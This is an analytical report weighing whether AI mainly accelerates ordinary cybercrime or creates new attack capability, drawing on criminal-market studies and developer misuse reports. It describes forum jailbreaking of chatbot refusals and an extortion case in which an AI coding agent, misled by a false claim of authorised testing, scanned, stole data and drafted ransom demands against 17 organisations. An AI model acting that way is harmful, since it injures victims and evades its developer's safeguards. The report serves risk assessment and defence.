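# AI and offensive cyber: faster ordinary crime or new capability?

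## What is the dispute about?

Offensive cyber operations are attempts to break into, steal from or disable someone else's computer systems. Criminals carry them out for money and states for espionage or sabotage, and both now use AI models to help. People who assess the risks of AI agree on this but disagree about the main danger. Some think it is acceleration, where AI makes known kinds of attack so much faster, cheaper and more numerous that defences cannot keep up, even if attackers invent nothing new. Others think it is new capability, where AI makes possible attacks that the attacker, or any human team, could not have carried out before, so that even the best-defended systems are no longer safe.

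The answer affects what AI developers should test for. If the danger is new capability, they should test whether a model can break into well-defended systems, but if it is acceleration, they also need to test the duller parts of an attack. In early 2025, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, found that evaluators gave much of their attention to exploiting software flaws. They often overlooked researching targets, hiding from defenders and keeping a foothold, where AI showed significant potential. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that there is still no widely accepted framework for measuring any of this.

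The dispute also affects which models developers hold back. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes Astra, a model then in development. The company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber abilities, so it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed Astra's release and, days later, opened less restricted cyber models to vetted defenders in two tiers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model, introduced in November, that the company trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reports that this model was at first available only to a small number of approved customers.

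Withholding the strongest AI models makes sense if the worst attacks depend on them. It does much less to stop AI from speeding up ordinary crime, because models already on sale may be enough for that. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse it had disrupted, the attackers in the cyber cases used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and never its more capable Fable and Mythos models. But Fable and Mythos also had tighter safeguards, so these cases don't show what attackers would do with free access to them.

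Advice on defence spending splits along similar lines, though less cleanly. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a strong form of the acceleration claim and gives mostly traditional advice: protect logins, patch quickly, and divide networks so that one break-in does not open everything. *A Mythos moment?*, a 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, presents using frontier AI models to review code and fix flaws as the urgent step. An organisation can do both, and CSIS also wants defenders to use AI, but a fixed budget means choosing which comes first.

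### One ordinary intrusion

Most of the terms used in the dispute refer to particular stages of an attack, so it helps to follow one attack from beginning to end. In this invented but ordinary example, a criminal gang attacks a freight company with four hundred employees.

The gang starts by choosing its victim. It scans the internet for companies that use a certain brand of remote-access gateway, the device through which staff log in from home, and rules out those too poor to pay. It then looks up who works in the accounts department. Specialists call this reconnaissance. It is the first stage of the attack chain, which runs from choosing a target to theft, extortion or damage. The number of stages is a matter of convenience. Rodriguez and colleagues use a seven-stage version from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, while DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, an early study from 2024, condenses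 the fourteen steps of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, into five.

Next the gang needs a way in, and the simplest is somebody's password. An employee may type one into a fake login page, or the gang may buy one through cybercrime-as-a-service, the market in which criminals sell or rent tools, access and skills to each other. An intruder who logs in as a real employee may not need malicious software. According to CSIS, 82 percent of the intrusions that defenders detected in 2025 involved none.

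The other way in is through the software. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses it. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit are separate skills. Someone may notice that a program mishandles its memory without knowing which input would let them take control of the machine. Much of Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) depends on this distinction.

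A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not know about, so no fix exists when the attacker strikes. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that discovering one can take months of expert work. An N-day is a vulnerability that is already public, and usually patched, but still present on systems whose owners have not yet updated them. The freight company's gateway is three weeks behind on its updates, so the gang can use an N-day. It has to get in before the company's IT department installs the update, and attackers now begin scanning for a new flaw within minutes of its publication, according to CSIS.

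Once inside, the gang controls one ordinary account on one machine, which is of little use by itself. The gang has to gain wider permissions and move between machines until it reaches the customer database and the backups, without setting off an alarm. This is slow and risky against a hardened target, meaning a system whose owners keep it patched, monitored and defended to a professional standard. The freight company is an easier target because it has a single undivided network and three people in IT.

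Traditionally, a person carried out this stage by typing a command, reading the result and deciding what to try next. An agent framework, which practitioners also call scaffolding, can take over part of that work. It is software that lets an AI model use tools, keep notes and carry out many steps without a prompt for each. A language model on its own only produces text, so the framework runs the commands in that text, passes the results back to the model and repeats the cycle. Some frameworks are free to download, including PentAGI, which Anthropic singles out because it reproduces much of what a suspected state group had used in 2025.

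The gang then steals copies of contracts, payroll records and scans of drivers' passports, and someone has to work out which of these the company would pay to keep private. Finally, the gang extorts the company by encrypting its servers so that no truck can leave the depot and threatening to publish the files. Someone must negotiate with the company by message, guess what it can afford, and launder the money.

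Help at one of these stages does not necessarily lead to more completed attacks. The bottleneck is the stage whose cost or difficulty limits how many attacks happen. If the gang's only negotiator can handle five victims at a time, a tool that doubles its break-ins gives it a longer queue but not much more income. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks by combining the security company Mandiant's records of real breaches with experts' estimates of what each stage costs an attacker, and they focused their tests on the stages they found to be hard. A model's high score on a stage that was already easy is weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

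Similar caution applies to AI's contribution to the attack as a whole. Uplift is the difference between what an attacker can do with AI and what they could do without it, including by buying what others had for sale. Anthropic looks at uplift in speed, scale and depth. Assessing any of these requires estimating what would have happened without AI, and an investigator who has only the logs of the actual attack must use judgement to make that estimate.

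### Autonomy, volume and reach

Arguments about AI and hacking tend to mix three questions: how much of the work the AI does (autonomy), how many attacks it allows (volume), and whether it gets attackers to targets or flaws that people could not reach (reach). A dramatic answer to one is easily mistaken for a dramatic answer to all three. Some invented cases show how the answers can differ.

The first issue is autonomy. For example, a gang gives an agent framework the name of one dental clinic and does nothing more after the first minute. Overnight, the software logs in with a password from an old leak, copies the patient files and leaves a ransom note. The attack runs without human help, but it has only one victim and uses only techniques that are older than the model.

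As an example of higher volume, suppose three fraudsters who send fake invoices to small firms start using a chatbot to draft and translate. They go from approaching forty firms a week in one language to six hundred in nine. The AI does not act by itself, since the fraudsters still pick each target, press send and answer each reply. The trick is also decades old, but far more firms lose money.

AI can also extend an attacker's reach with little automation and almost no increase in the number of attacks. Suppose an intelligence service wants to get into one ministry's satellite modems, and its specialists have twice searched the modem's code for flaws without success. On the third attempt, they spend four months directing an AI model through the code function by function, and it finds a flaw they had missed. They use the flaw in a single attack.

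In practice, the three influence each other. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that full automation would remove the human bottleneck and might let attackers work at a much greater scale, so autonomy could also increase volume. Whether it does depends on what the next bottleneck is. In one real case, autonomy was high but the methods were ordinary. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave its maximum risk score to the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable range of techniques. This is only partial evidence about reach, because a count of techniques measures breadth, not difficulty.

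Developers have to choose among these dimensions when they write a cyber threshold, the level of cyber ability at which a developer's own rules demand stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" level, the one at issue with Astra, covers a model that can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical systems "without human intervention". It also covers a model that can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Either way the model must have reach and autonomy together. A model that helped thousands of people run old attacks against unpatched companies would not meet that description, however much damage they did. (OpenAI has a lower level, High, beneath it.)

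Rodriguez and colleagues divide the subject in nearly the same way, into capability uplift, throughput uplift and novel risks from autonomous systems. Throughput uplift is close to volume. However, they use capability uplift to mean that more people become able to launch sophisticated attacks, rather than that AI enables attacks nobody could launch before.

### New to the attacker, or new to anyone

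Much of the disagreement depends on what "new capability" means. The term can describe an attack that professionals already know but the attacker could not have carried out last year, or one that even the best human team could not have carried out. People who use the term without saying which they mean will misunderstand each other.

People have long carried out attacks that were new to them but not to others. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay in Schneier on Security, starts from 1998, when seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in thirty minutes. That was partly bravado, but whatever they could do depended on skill. "Script kiddies" understood little about computers and ran tools that others had written. They had ability without skill, and as the tools spread, the number of potential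 attackers grew. According to the essay, AI is widening this existing gap between skill and ability.

Anthropic made the modern version of the claim in a September 2026 report: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its examples include a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access keys to sustain a campaign against several victims, which a year earlier would have required many skilled operators. If the report is right, AI gave this hacker a capability that skilled teams already had. Bengio and colleagues, writing seven months earlier, were more hesitant. They found it unclear whether AI tools for developing attacks had enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own level, but thought that some of the people who stole data and passwords would have been unlikely to attack at all without AI. Part of the gap may be due to the seven months between the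 reports, which is a long time in this field. Another part is that a developer can see what an attacker asked its model to do, but not what the attacker would have managed without it.

Evidence for attacks that are new to anyone has to come from what the strongest models can find. Epoch AI collected reports from organisations that had used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to check their own software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. The model did find individual bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested programs. "New to anyone" therefore needs some care too, because people might have been able to find a flaw even if nobody had. An attacker who holds such a flaw has a working zero-day in either case.

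The two meanings also call for different responses. DFRLab asks separately whether AI improves attackers who are already skilled and whether it enables more people to attack. The first possibility raises worries about espionage and the security of sensitive systems, while the second raises worries about a surge of fairly crude attacks on organisations that already struggle with the current number.

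Suppose a beginner with an AI model does to the freight company what the gang did. An analyst on the acceleration side calls this ordinary crime, because stolen databases and ransom notes are long familiar. An analyst on the other side calls it new capability, because the beginner could not have written any of the code. Neither is wrong about the facts. CSIS describes AI as expanding who can carry out elite-level attacks without revolutionising what is possible, and counts this as acceleration, but it could just as well count as new capability for those attackers. Even if new capability includes what is new only to the attacker, the second analyst still has to show that the beginner could not have paid for the same result. If the beginner could have afforded to buy the same break-in a year earlier, the attack was already within reach and AI only saved some money and trouble.

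## What could criminals already buy before AI?

When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, a person with little technical skill could already buy or rent help with most stages of an attack like the one on the freight company. The sellers were other criminals, each specialising in one part of the work. This market, called cybercrime-as-a-service, still exists and is the baseline for judging what AI adds.

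### Who sells what

A criminal can buy a way into an organisation from an initial access broker, another criminal who breaks in and sells the access. According to *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025), an assessment by the EU police agency Europol, brokers exploit known flaws in unpatched systems, guess passwords on badly configured services and use stolen logins. Someone who buys a working login for the freight company's gateway does not need to know how to break in.

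A loader is a small malicious program that installs other malware on a computer it has infected. Loader operators infect thousands of machines and charge customers to put their own software on them. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) lists prices for this and many other services. Installation on a thousand computers cost $100 to $180 in the United States or Britain, $20 to $160 elsewhere in Europe and less than $10 in the rest of the world. Buyers paid more for countries where bank and card details were worth more.

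Phishing kits are ready-made fake login pages that collect the passwords people type into them. *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) notes that a buyer can put one online in moments and that the kits had barely changed in fifteen years.

Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, are among the cheapest services on sale. In the 2015 list, small attacks cost $10 a month and a day of very large ones cost $200. Leaked records from one rental service showed more than 300 customers and 48,000 attacks. Somebody used this kind of attack against Britain's Labour Party before the 2019 election. A party official called it sophisticated, although anyone could have ordered one for a few pounds.

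Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files. Its developers leave most of the attacks to partners called affiliates. According to Collier and Clayton, the developer supplies the malware, a dashboard for tracking the break-ins and storage for the stolen files, which the developer publishes if negotiations fail. The affiliate delivers the malware and sets, collects and launders the ransom. The affiliate usually keeps 70 to 80 percent, and the developer takes the rest. Spammers had worked on commission long before. Sellers of counterfeit pills and handbags ran the web shop and handled payments, while independent spammers brought in customers and earned 30 to 50 percent of each sale.

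These businesses need servers that stay online when victims and police complain, so they use "bulletproof" hosting companies, which ignore complaints. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes how many of these companies rent their machines through several layers of intermediaries in different countries, which slows investigators down. Attackers also rent proxies, which relay their traffic through other people's computers to hide where it comes from. In 2015, 150 proxies cost $25 a month.

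Finally, some people specialize in turning the proceeds into usable money. Some recruit "money mules", who forward stolen funds through their own accounts and may believe they have found an honest job working from home. Victims mostly pay ransoms in cryptocurrency, which launderers send through mixing services that blend many people's coins to obscure the trail. Thomas and colleagues found no price for laundering comparable to the dollar or two they could put on a thousand solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. They described this part of the trade as opaque to researchers.

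### How skill became something to buy

The first hackers had no such market. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes cybercrime in the 1980s and early 1990s as the work of a few fairly skilled people who built their own tools. Early spammers also had to do everything themselves, from sending the email to storing the goods and answering customers.

Skilled hackers then began to sell their tools. The tools were hard to use, so a second trade developed in helping customers set them up. Eventually, sellers found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the service. Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins that appeared in 2007, went through all of these stages. It first sold for several thousand dollars a copy. After its source code leaked, nobody needed to pay for the program, but many people still could not use it and paid others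 a monthly fee to configure and maintain it. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, a 2020 paper by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, uses Zeus as one of three case studies of this change and concludes that customers of such shared services "require no technical skill whatsoever".

By 2011 criminals could pay others to install malware on victims' computers, and these services were spreading at least 60 percent of the most common malware families. Criminals rarely invented attack methods, which mostly came from academics, security companies and intelligence services. They waited until somebody had packaged a known method for sale or posted it for free. The British teenagers who broke into the telecoms company TalkTalk in 2015 used a technique older than they were. In 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire copied a gift-voucher website, bought Google adverts to put his copy above the real one and took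 £6,000 in a week. Police later found that £323,000 had passed through his PayPal accounts. The judge called the fraud sophisticated, but Collier and Clayton call it run-of-the-mill. They say nearly everyone involved in a case gains from exaggerating its sophistication, because victims look less careless, police look less slow and security companies sell more products. A company that announces that AI has made an attack sophisticated may have similar reasons to exaggerate.

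Even the most important recent change in ransomware was to the business model and needed little new technology. Early versions mostly locked the files of private individuals. CryptoLocker, which spread in 2013 and 2014, demanded $100 to $400 from each victim, and 1.3 percent paid, according to press reports. Later gangs targeted companies, which could pay far more, and copied the data before encrypting it so that victims with good backups still had a reason to pay.

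As technical skill became easier to buy, much of the remaining work was dull. Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran denial-of-service services and read the forums where criminals trade. The interviewees spent most of their time on maintenance, such as replacing servers after a hosting company removed them, dealing with payment problems and explaining the service to confused customers. Forum moderators did similar chores, often for about $20 a month. Few people were both able and willing to manage servers well, and a service could lose its customers quickly when one of them left. One operator quit after almost a year, having "lost all motivation".

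Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill is now of only marginal importance to most cybercrime, and that criminals who want to grow are more often held back by administration, customer management and cashing out. If they are right, an AI model that writes better malware would do little about what usually limits these criminals. A model that reliably kept servers running and answered customers might increase crime more, although it would look much less alarming in a test.

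### What this means for measuring uplift

Specialisation had already lowered the barrier to entry for cybercrime before AI, because specialists sold to people who lacked their skills. The Global Initiative, a network that studies organised crime, places more weight on the change AI brings. It argues that criminals have until now tended to specialise in one phase of an attack, but that with AI a person with a basic understanding of technology can "in theory" carry out extremely damaging attacks. Europol's 2026 assessment similarly describes AI as lowering the barrier to entry.

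So the uplift from AI depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a beginner working alone has no chance of extorting money from a mid-sized company. With $5,000 to spend on services, the chance rises to 10 percent, and with the same $5,000 and an AI model it rises to 13 percent. AI seems to add 13 percentage points when compared with the beginner working alone, but 10 of those points come from services the beginner could already buy, so AI adds only 3.

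A trial that compares beginners who have an AI model with beginners who have only a search engine measures how far AI replaces skill, but leaves out the market where the second group could have rented that skill. Researchers cannot have volunteers buy from criminal forums, but they could give the comparison group a phishing kit, some existing malware and a working login to a simulated company. This would be closer to the choice that real attackers face.

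The market is a much weaker baseline for attacks on hardened targets. Its products suit attacks on the many organisations that neglect routine security. The British government estimated in 2011 that simple good practice would remove the weaknesses behind at least 80 percent of successful attacks. Collier and Clayton acknowledge that some operations are sophisticated, such as Stuxnet, the malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, and no beginner could have rented that. The market's existence is therefore evidence against many claims that AI gives ordinary criminals new capability, but it is little help in judging whether AI can do what no human team could.

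### One ransomware attack, with and without AI

This time, the freight company's attacker is an affiliate with some money and modest skills who buys as much as possible. The affiliate emails staff a link to a page running an exploit kit, a package of ready-made exploits that infects visitors' browsers. The kit installs a trojan, malware that hides on the computer and steals passwords. Later the affiliate encrypts the company's files with a partner's ransomware and knocks its website offline to add pressure.

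The prices below come from Thomas and colleagues and date from 2015 or earlier, so they are only a rough guide to the scale of the costs. The last column generously assumes that a model can write working replacements for everything that consists of text or code.

| Purchase | Published price | Cost if AI replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit, one month | $450 | none |
| Password-stealing trojan | $1,000–10,000 | none |
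| Two short English texts for the emails | $4–8 | none |
| 150 proxies, one month | $25 | $25 |
| Large denial-of-service attack, one day | $200 | $200 |
| **Total** | **about $1,700–10,700** | **$225, plus the AI model** |

AI removes most of these costs, but the table omits the largest payments because the affiliate makes them only if the attack succeeds. Suppose the company pays $200,000. The ransomware developer takes a quarter, leaving $150,000, and a launderer takes 15 percent of that (an assumed rate), leaving $127,500. After paying for the tools, the affiliate keeps between $116,800 and $125,800. With AI, the affiliate keeps about $127,300 before paying for the model, which is 1 to 9 percent more.

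If AI also replaces the developer, the affiliate saves the $50,000 share and ends up with almost $170,000, at least a third more than before. But the developer provides more than code. Before paying, a company has to believe it will get its files back, and an established ransomware brand has a track record. An affiliate with home-made ransomware would have to build that trust from nothing, and also run the storage and the site for publishing stolen files.

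Cheap tools make a bigger difference when the victim is small. If a dental clinic can pay only $5,000, the affiliate has about $3,200 left after the developer and the launderer take their shares. An affiliate who buys the tools makes $1,500 at the low prices and loses $7,500 at the high ones. One who uses AI makes about $3,000. Real gangs reuse their tools on many victims, so the difference is usually smaller. It still supports a forecast in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) that attackers will find it worthwhile to go after firms that once seemed too small for a tailored attack, which would be an acceleration of ordinary crime.

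The price list in the example also has no entry for the slow work inside the company's network, between stealing the password and encrypting the servers. A ransomware developer's dashboard helps to track this work, but the affiliate still has to do it or find a partner who can. Collier and Clayton compare the skills involved to those of professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, and say that much of this knowledge comes only with experience. Koch expects AI to help small criminal groups at this stage by summarising files and suggesting next steps, but says that advanced attacks still depend on the operator's judgement. If AI can substitute for that experience, it gives beginners something they could not easily have bought, so this stage is a better place to look for uplift than writing malware or phishing emails.

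AI hardly reduces the affiliate's other work. A chatbot can translate and polish the messages to the victim, but the affiliate still has to judge how much the company can afford and whether a refusal to pay is a bluff. AI also can't guarantee on the affiliate's behalf that stolen files will stay private.

Cashing out is harder still. Thomas and colleagues call payment a "unique bottleneck". When defenders took down MegaD, a large network of infected computers that sent spam, it was running again within a month because its owners could replace what they had lost. But just three banks handled the payments for 95 percent of the web addresses that spammers advertised. In 2011 and 2012, the owners of counterfeited brands disrupted payments for months at a time by complaining to the card networks, and one spammer wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm."

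Ransomware gangs avoid the card networks by demanding cryptocurrency, but someone must eventually exchange it for ordinary money, and governments increasingly require exchanges to identify their customers and report large transfers. Europol reports that criminals are responding by using harder-to-trace coins and offshore mixing services. An AI model might help a launderer with the paperwork, but it cannot supply an exchange that doesn't identify its customers or a person willing to hold a bank account in their own name. A gang that doubles its number of victims needs more of both.

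Criminals also still risk arrest, and much of that risk comes from those same dealings. More attacks mean more payments for police to trace and more partners who may talk to them.

### Does the market make AI look less important than it is?

Buying from criminals is harder than a price list makes it seem. Collier and colleagues stress that buyers need money and trustworthy sellers, and that forums are full of scams. A customer who pays for an exploit kit may still fail to make it work. Thomas and colleagues say that some sellers charged more than ten times the usual price and others delivered nothing. They also say it was still unclear how widely criminals used many of the services on offer.

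Buyers cannot rely on the marketplace either. Europol describes "exit scams" as endemic in 2025. In these scams, administrators close a market without warning and disappear with their customers' money. The better forums try to keep cheats out by vetting newcomers. Some interview applicants, or ask for references from known criminals and proof of past crimes, which beginners do not have. Police have exploited this system to gather evidence by posing as vetted members and even taking over whole forums.

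Someone using an AI model doesn't need an introduction to a seller or risk being cheated by one. According to Koch, AI reduces the effort of coordinating with others, as well as the time and skill needed. If a beginner could never have found an honest seller, the right comparison is with what the beginner could have done alone, not with what was for sale.

Adjusting the price answers part of this objection. If one seller in three is a cheat, a $1,000 tool costs $1,500 on average, because the buyer sometimes has to pay twice or more. The baseline should also include the time spent searching and the risk of meeting an undercover officer. These additions make the market less attractive, but they do not put many standard products out of reach. Van Wegberg (2018), who studied eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, reasons that one-off purchases between strangers require highly standardised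 goods. That describes a phishing kit but not a partner who will spend three weeks inside a company's network, so these obstacles matter most for the services that already had few listed prices.

AI also removes only some of the dealings that expose a criminal. An affiliate who no longer needs a malware seller still needs a hosting provider and a money launderer, either of whom may turn out to be a thief or a police officer. Using a commercial AI model adds to the exposure because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, chatbots give law enforcement another place to watch what people do. This does not apply to a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

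Comparing AI with what criminals could already buy therefore understates its effect more for some attackers than for others. It understates the effect only slightly for an established gang, because the gang already has money, suppliers and a reputation. A teenager with no contacts may gain a good deal from an AI model, but would still have trouble getting paid.

Some attackers do not need to get paid. States that want to spy or sabotage could always buy criminal services. Europol describes these "hybrid threat actors" as simply another customer, and they can afford good services. A lone attacker with a political grievance, like the hacker in Anthropic's September 2026 report, may have neither money nor contacts, so the market offered them less than anyone else. But they also have no ransom to negotiate or money to launder, so the bottlenecks that restrain ordinary criminals do little to restrain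 them. Comparing AI with what criminals could already buy therefore understates its effect most for these lone attackers.

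## How do ordinary criminals use AI?

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported finding five known hacking groups, all linked to states, among the users of OpenAI's models. OpenAI closed their accounts. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how the groups used the models. A Russian military intelligence unit asked about satellite communications and radar imaging. A North Korean group looked up experts on North Korea and drafted emails probably intended for such people. An Iranian group wrote phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a fake website. Two Chinese groups translated text, fixed their code and read up on intelligence agencies and hacking tools. All five groups also asked for help with simple programming.

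Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI saw a new method of attack, and Microsoft found no significant attacks that used the models it was monitoring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) says these findings match earlier tests, in which GPT-4 gave attackers little beyond what publicly available non-AI tools already offered. The search covered only groups that Microsoft already knew, which had skilled staff before they started using chatbots, so it shows little about beginners.

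In October 2025, OpenAI still saw no evidence that its models were giving attackers new capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). Attackers were mostly adding AI to tools they already had. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) mentions Russian-language groups that tried to refine their password-stealing malware.

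Ordinary criminals usually have less skill than state hackers, but they need less, because they can buy so much from each other. Some of the first AI products aimed at them came from that market.

### Chatbots without restrictions

Commercial chatbots refuse many criminal requests. People try to get round these refusals with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks. From 2023, sellers on criminal forums also advertised chatbots, such as WormGPT, that supposedly had no restrictions.

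Hughes and colleagues studied this trade in CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They searched it for AI terms and kept 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. Software sorted these by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them. They chose 600 at random, and a language model picked the rest because they seemed to be about coding with AI. The model's selection was misleading by itself because it was full of long conversations about AI coding, which was a small part of what forum members did with AI in the random sample.

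The researchers found many people asking for free access to the unrestricted chatbots, but hardly anyone describing a success with them. Users complained that the tools could not produce working code without an expert's guidance. One heavily publicised product left the market, and people who said they were its developers admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot built on a freely available model. They wrote that anyone could do as well by jailbreaking ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which found that 212 such services relied on eight underlying services.

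Interest in these products fell after early 2024, and forum members turned to jailbreaking the mainstream models. But after late 2024, a new jailbreak usually worked for a week at most. Some people switched to open models running on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working, but these models were slower and less capable. Others traded accounts on the commercial chatbots, and by 2026 scammers were selling forum members fake access to Claude. Hughes and colleagues conclude that restrictions on AI models hold back large-scale criminal use by beginners, although a motivated attacker can get past them. That protection will weaken if open models catch up.

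### Phishing emails

Phishing is an obvious use for a language model. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared four kinds of email by the share of recipients who clicked the link. Ordinary phishing emails, the control, had a click rate of 12 percent. Emails by human experts reached 54 percent, as did emails from an AI system that gathered public information about each recipient and wrote the message without human help. When a person could correct the system's research or wording, the rate was 56 percent. About 40 percent of the people who got AI emails said the personal details made them trust the message more, compared with about 20 percent for the experts' emails and nobody in the control group.

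How much AI helps therefore depends on what the criminals did before. Suppose an expert takes half an hour to research and write each email. A gang that already employs an expert would get no more clicks by switching to AI, but would save 500 hours on every thousand emails. A gang that could only afford to send ordinary emails would get 540 clicks per thousand instead of 120, and so find many more victims. Both cases are acceleration rather than new capability, since the human experts did just as well as AI.

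*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails based on people's public social media posts with real phishing emails from an industry group's collection. Participants found the AI emails less suspicious, especially the more personal ones. However, they were rating emails rather than deciding whether to click in their own inbox, and the study did not compare the AI with a skilled human writer.

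A click on a phishing link does not necessarily lead to a break-in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, most of them from before November 2025, found that the share that began with phishing had barely changed over several years. Yet phishing made up 44 percent of the break-in methods for which people banned by Anthropic for misusing Claude had sought AI help. Verizon suggests that AI may improve inexperienced groups' English without making their attacks on organisations more successful. The steady share is only weak evidence against an effect, because phishing's share can stay the same while the number of attacks grows. Verizon also leaves out fraud against private individuals, where better writing might matter more.

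### Voices, faces and false employees

AI can also imitate a person's voice or face. In early 2025, one forum member described using a "model face" to sell sexual content. The member answered messages in a cloned voice, produced photos with the customer's name on request and occasionally made a live video call using a deepfake, an AI-generated likeness. Hughes and colleagues point out that people in this trade had long used packs of ready-made pictures and videos to pose as someone else. AI let them respond to each customer, which they could only do poorly with the old packs.

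AI did not make the business easy. Forum members complained that the market was full, that customers had become suspicious and that some customers now preferred to talk to a chatbot. A few members responded by advertising real human contact at a higher price.

There is less evidence about deepfakes in fraud against companies. Forum members mostly discussed news stories about this kind of fraud, and Hughes and colleagues think more professional groups may be committing it out of sight. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports an IBM estimate that attackers used AI in a quarter of data breaches over the past year, up 56 percent from the 2025 figure. But IBM sells security products, and its estimate combines deepfakes with AI-enabled malware, so it does not show how common impersonation is.

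Some impersonators also use AI to get and keep jobs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes North Koreans who used false identities to get remote programming jobs at Western companies and earn money for the regime. They used Claude to invent work histories, prepare for interviews and do the work itself. They seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without it, and one asked it what a colleague's smiley meant. About 80 percent of their Claude use appeared consistent with having a job.

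North Korea had run this employment fraud for years with people trained at its elite universities, and the number of trained people limited how many jobs they could hold. AI eased that limit by letting people without that training work as programmers. This was a new capability for those workers, but the regime was expanding a fraud it already knew how to commit.

### A ransomware seller who needed AI

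The same Anthropic report contains a clearer example of someone selling malware they apparently could not have written alone. From at least January 2025, a seller in Britain advertised ransomware on several dark-web forums. The program cost $400, a kit with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding malware from antivirus software cost $1,200. The ransomware encrypted files, deleted the copies that Windows keeps for recovery and used several tricks to avoid security software. Anthropic concluded from the seller's conversations with Claude that the seller could not have built the encryption or fixed problems without Claude.

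So the seller gained the ability to make and sell ransomware, even if they could already have bought it from somebody else. The code was new, but the encryption and evasion methods Anthropic describes were already known. The customers gained least, because they could already get ransomware from other developers, usually for a share of the ransom. A fixed price of $400 might appeal to a buyer whom no established gang would accept, though the product lacked such a gang's reputation. Anthropic gives no sales figures and names no victims, so it is unclear how much harm the seller did.

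Anthropic also found a skilled Russian-speaking developer who used Claude to write malware disguised as ordinary programs such as Zoom. The developer knew Windows well and knew what to ask for, so Claude mainly saved them time. Copies of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude producing the code.

Hughes and colleagues found no credible reports on the forums that AI had made malware meaningfully better. One member posted a method for hiding malware with the Chinese model DeepSeek, and another joked that a security analyst faced with it could go home after an hour. But forums are a poor place to look for sellers like the British one, who have good reason not to tell customers that they don't understand the malware they sell.

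### One extortionist and seventeen organisations

Anthropic's most serious case that August involved an extortionist who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can run commands as well as write them. The attacker gave it a file of preferred methods and falsely claimed to be an authorised security tester. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weaknesses, collected passwords, helped the attacker move through networks and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft software. In one month, the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

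The attacker threatened to publish the data Claude Code had copied, but did not encrypt anything. Claude Code sorted the stolen records and used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000. It also wrote a tailored ransom note for each victim, as well as "profit plans". One plan compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing its donors individually.

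Criminals could not easily buy a ready-made way to do the slow search through a victim's network or to judge what the victim could pay. If Claude Code did both well, it eased two bottlenecks. But Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid, so nobody can tell from this case whether the ransom advice was good.

Anthropic says that one person achieved the impact of a whole criminal team. It also says that the attacks would have been harder and slower by hand, which is a weaker claim than saying this person could not have done them without AI. The attacker knew enough to write down a set of methods and may have been able to attack one or two organisations alone, but had probably never attacked 17 in a month. Criminal teams already stole data and threatened to publish it, so this type of attack was not new. However, Anthropic had not previously seen an AI agent involved at every stage, making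 some of the decisions as well as carrying them out. This new way of organising the crime mainly increased its speed and volume.

Attackers ran further campaigns through AI agents in 2026. But AI developers publish their most striking cases, so those cases cannot show what most criminals do with AI.

### What 832 banned accounts show

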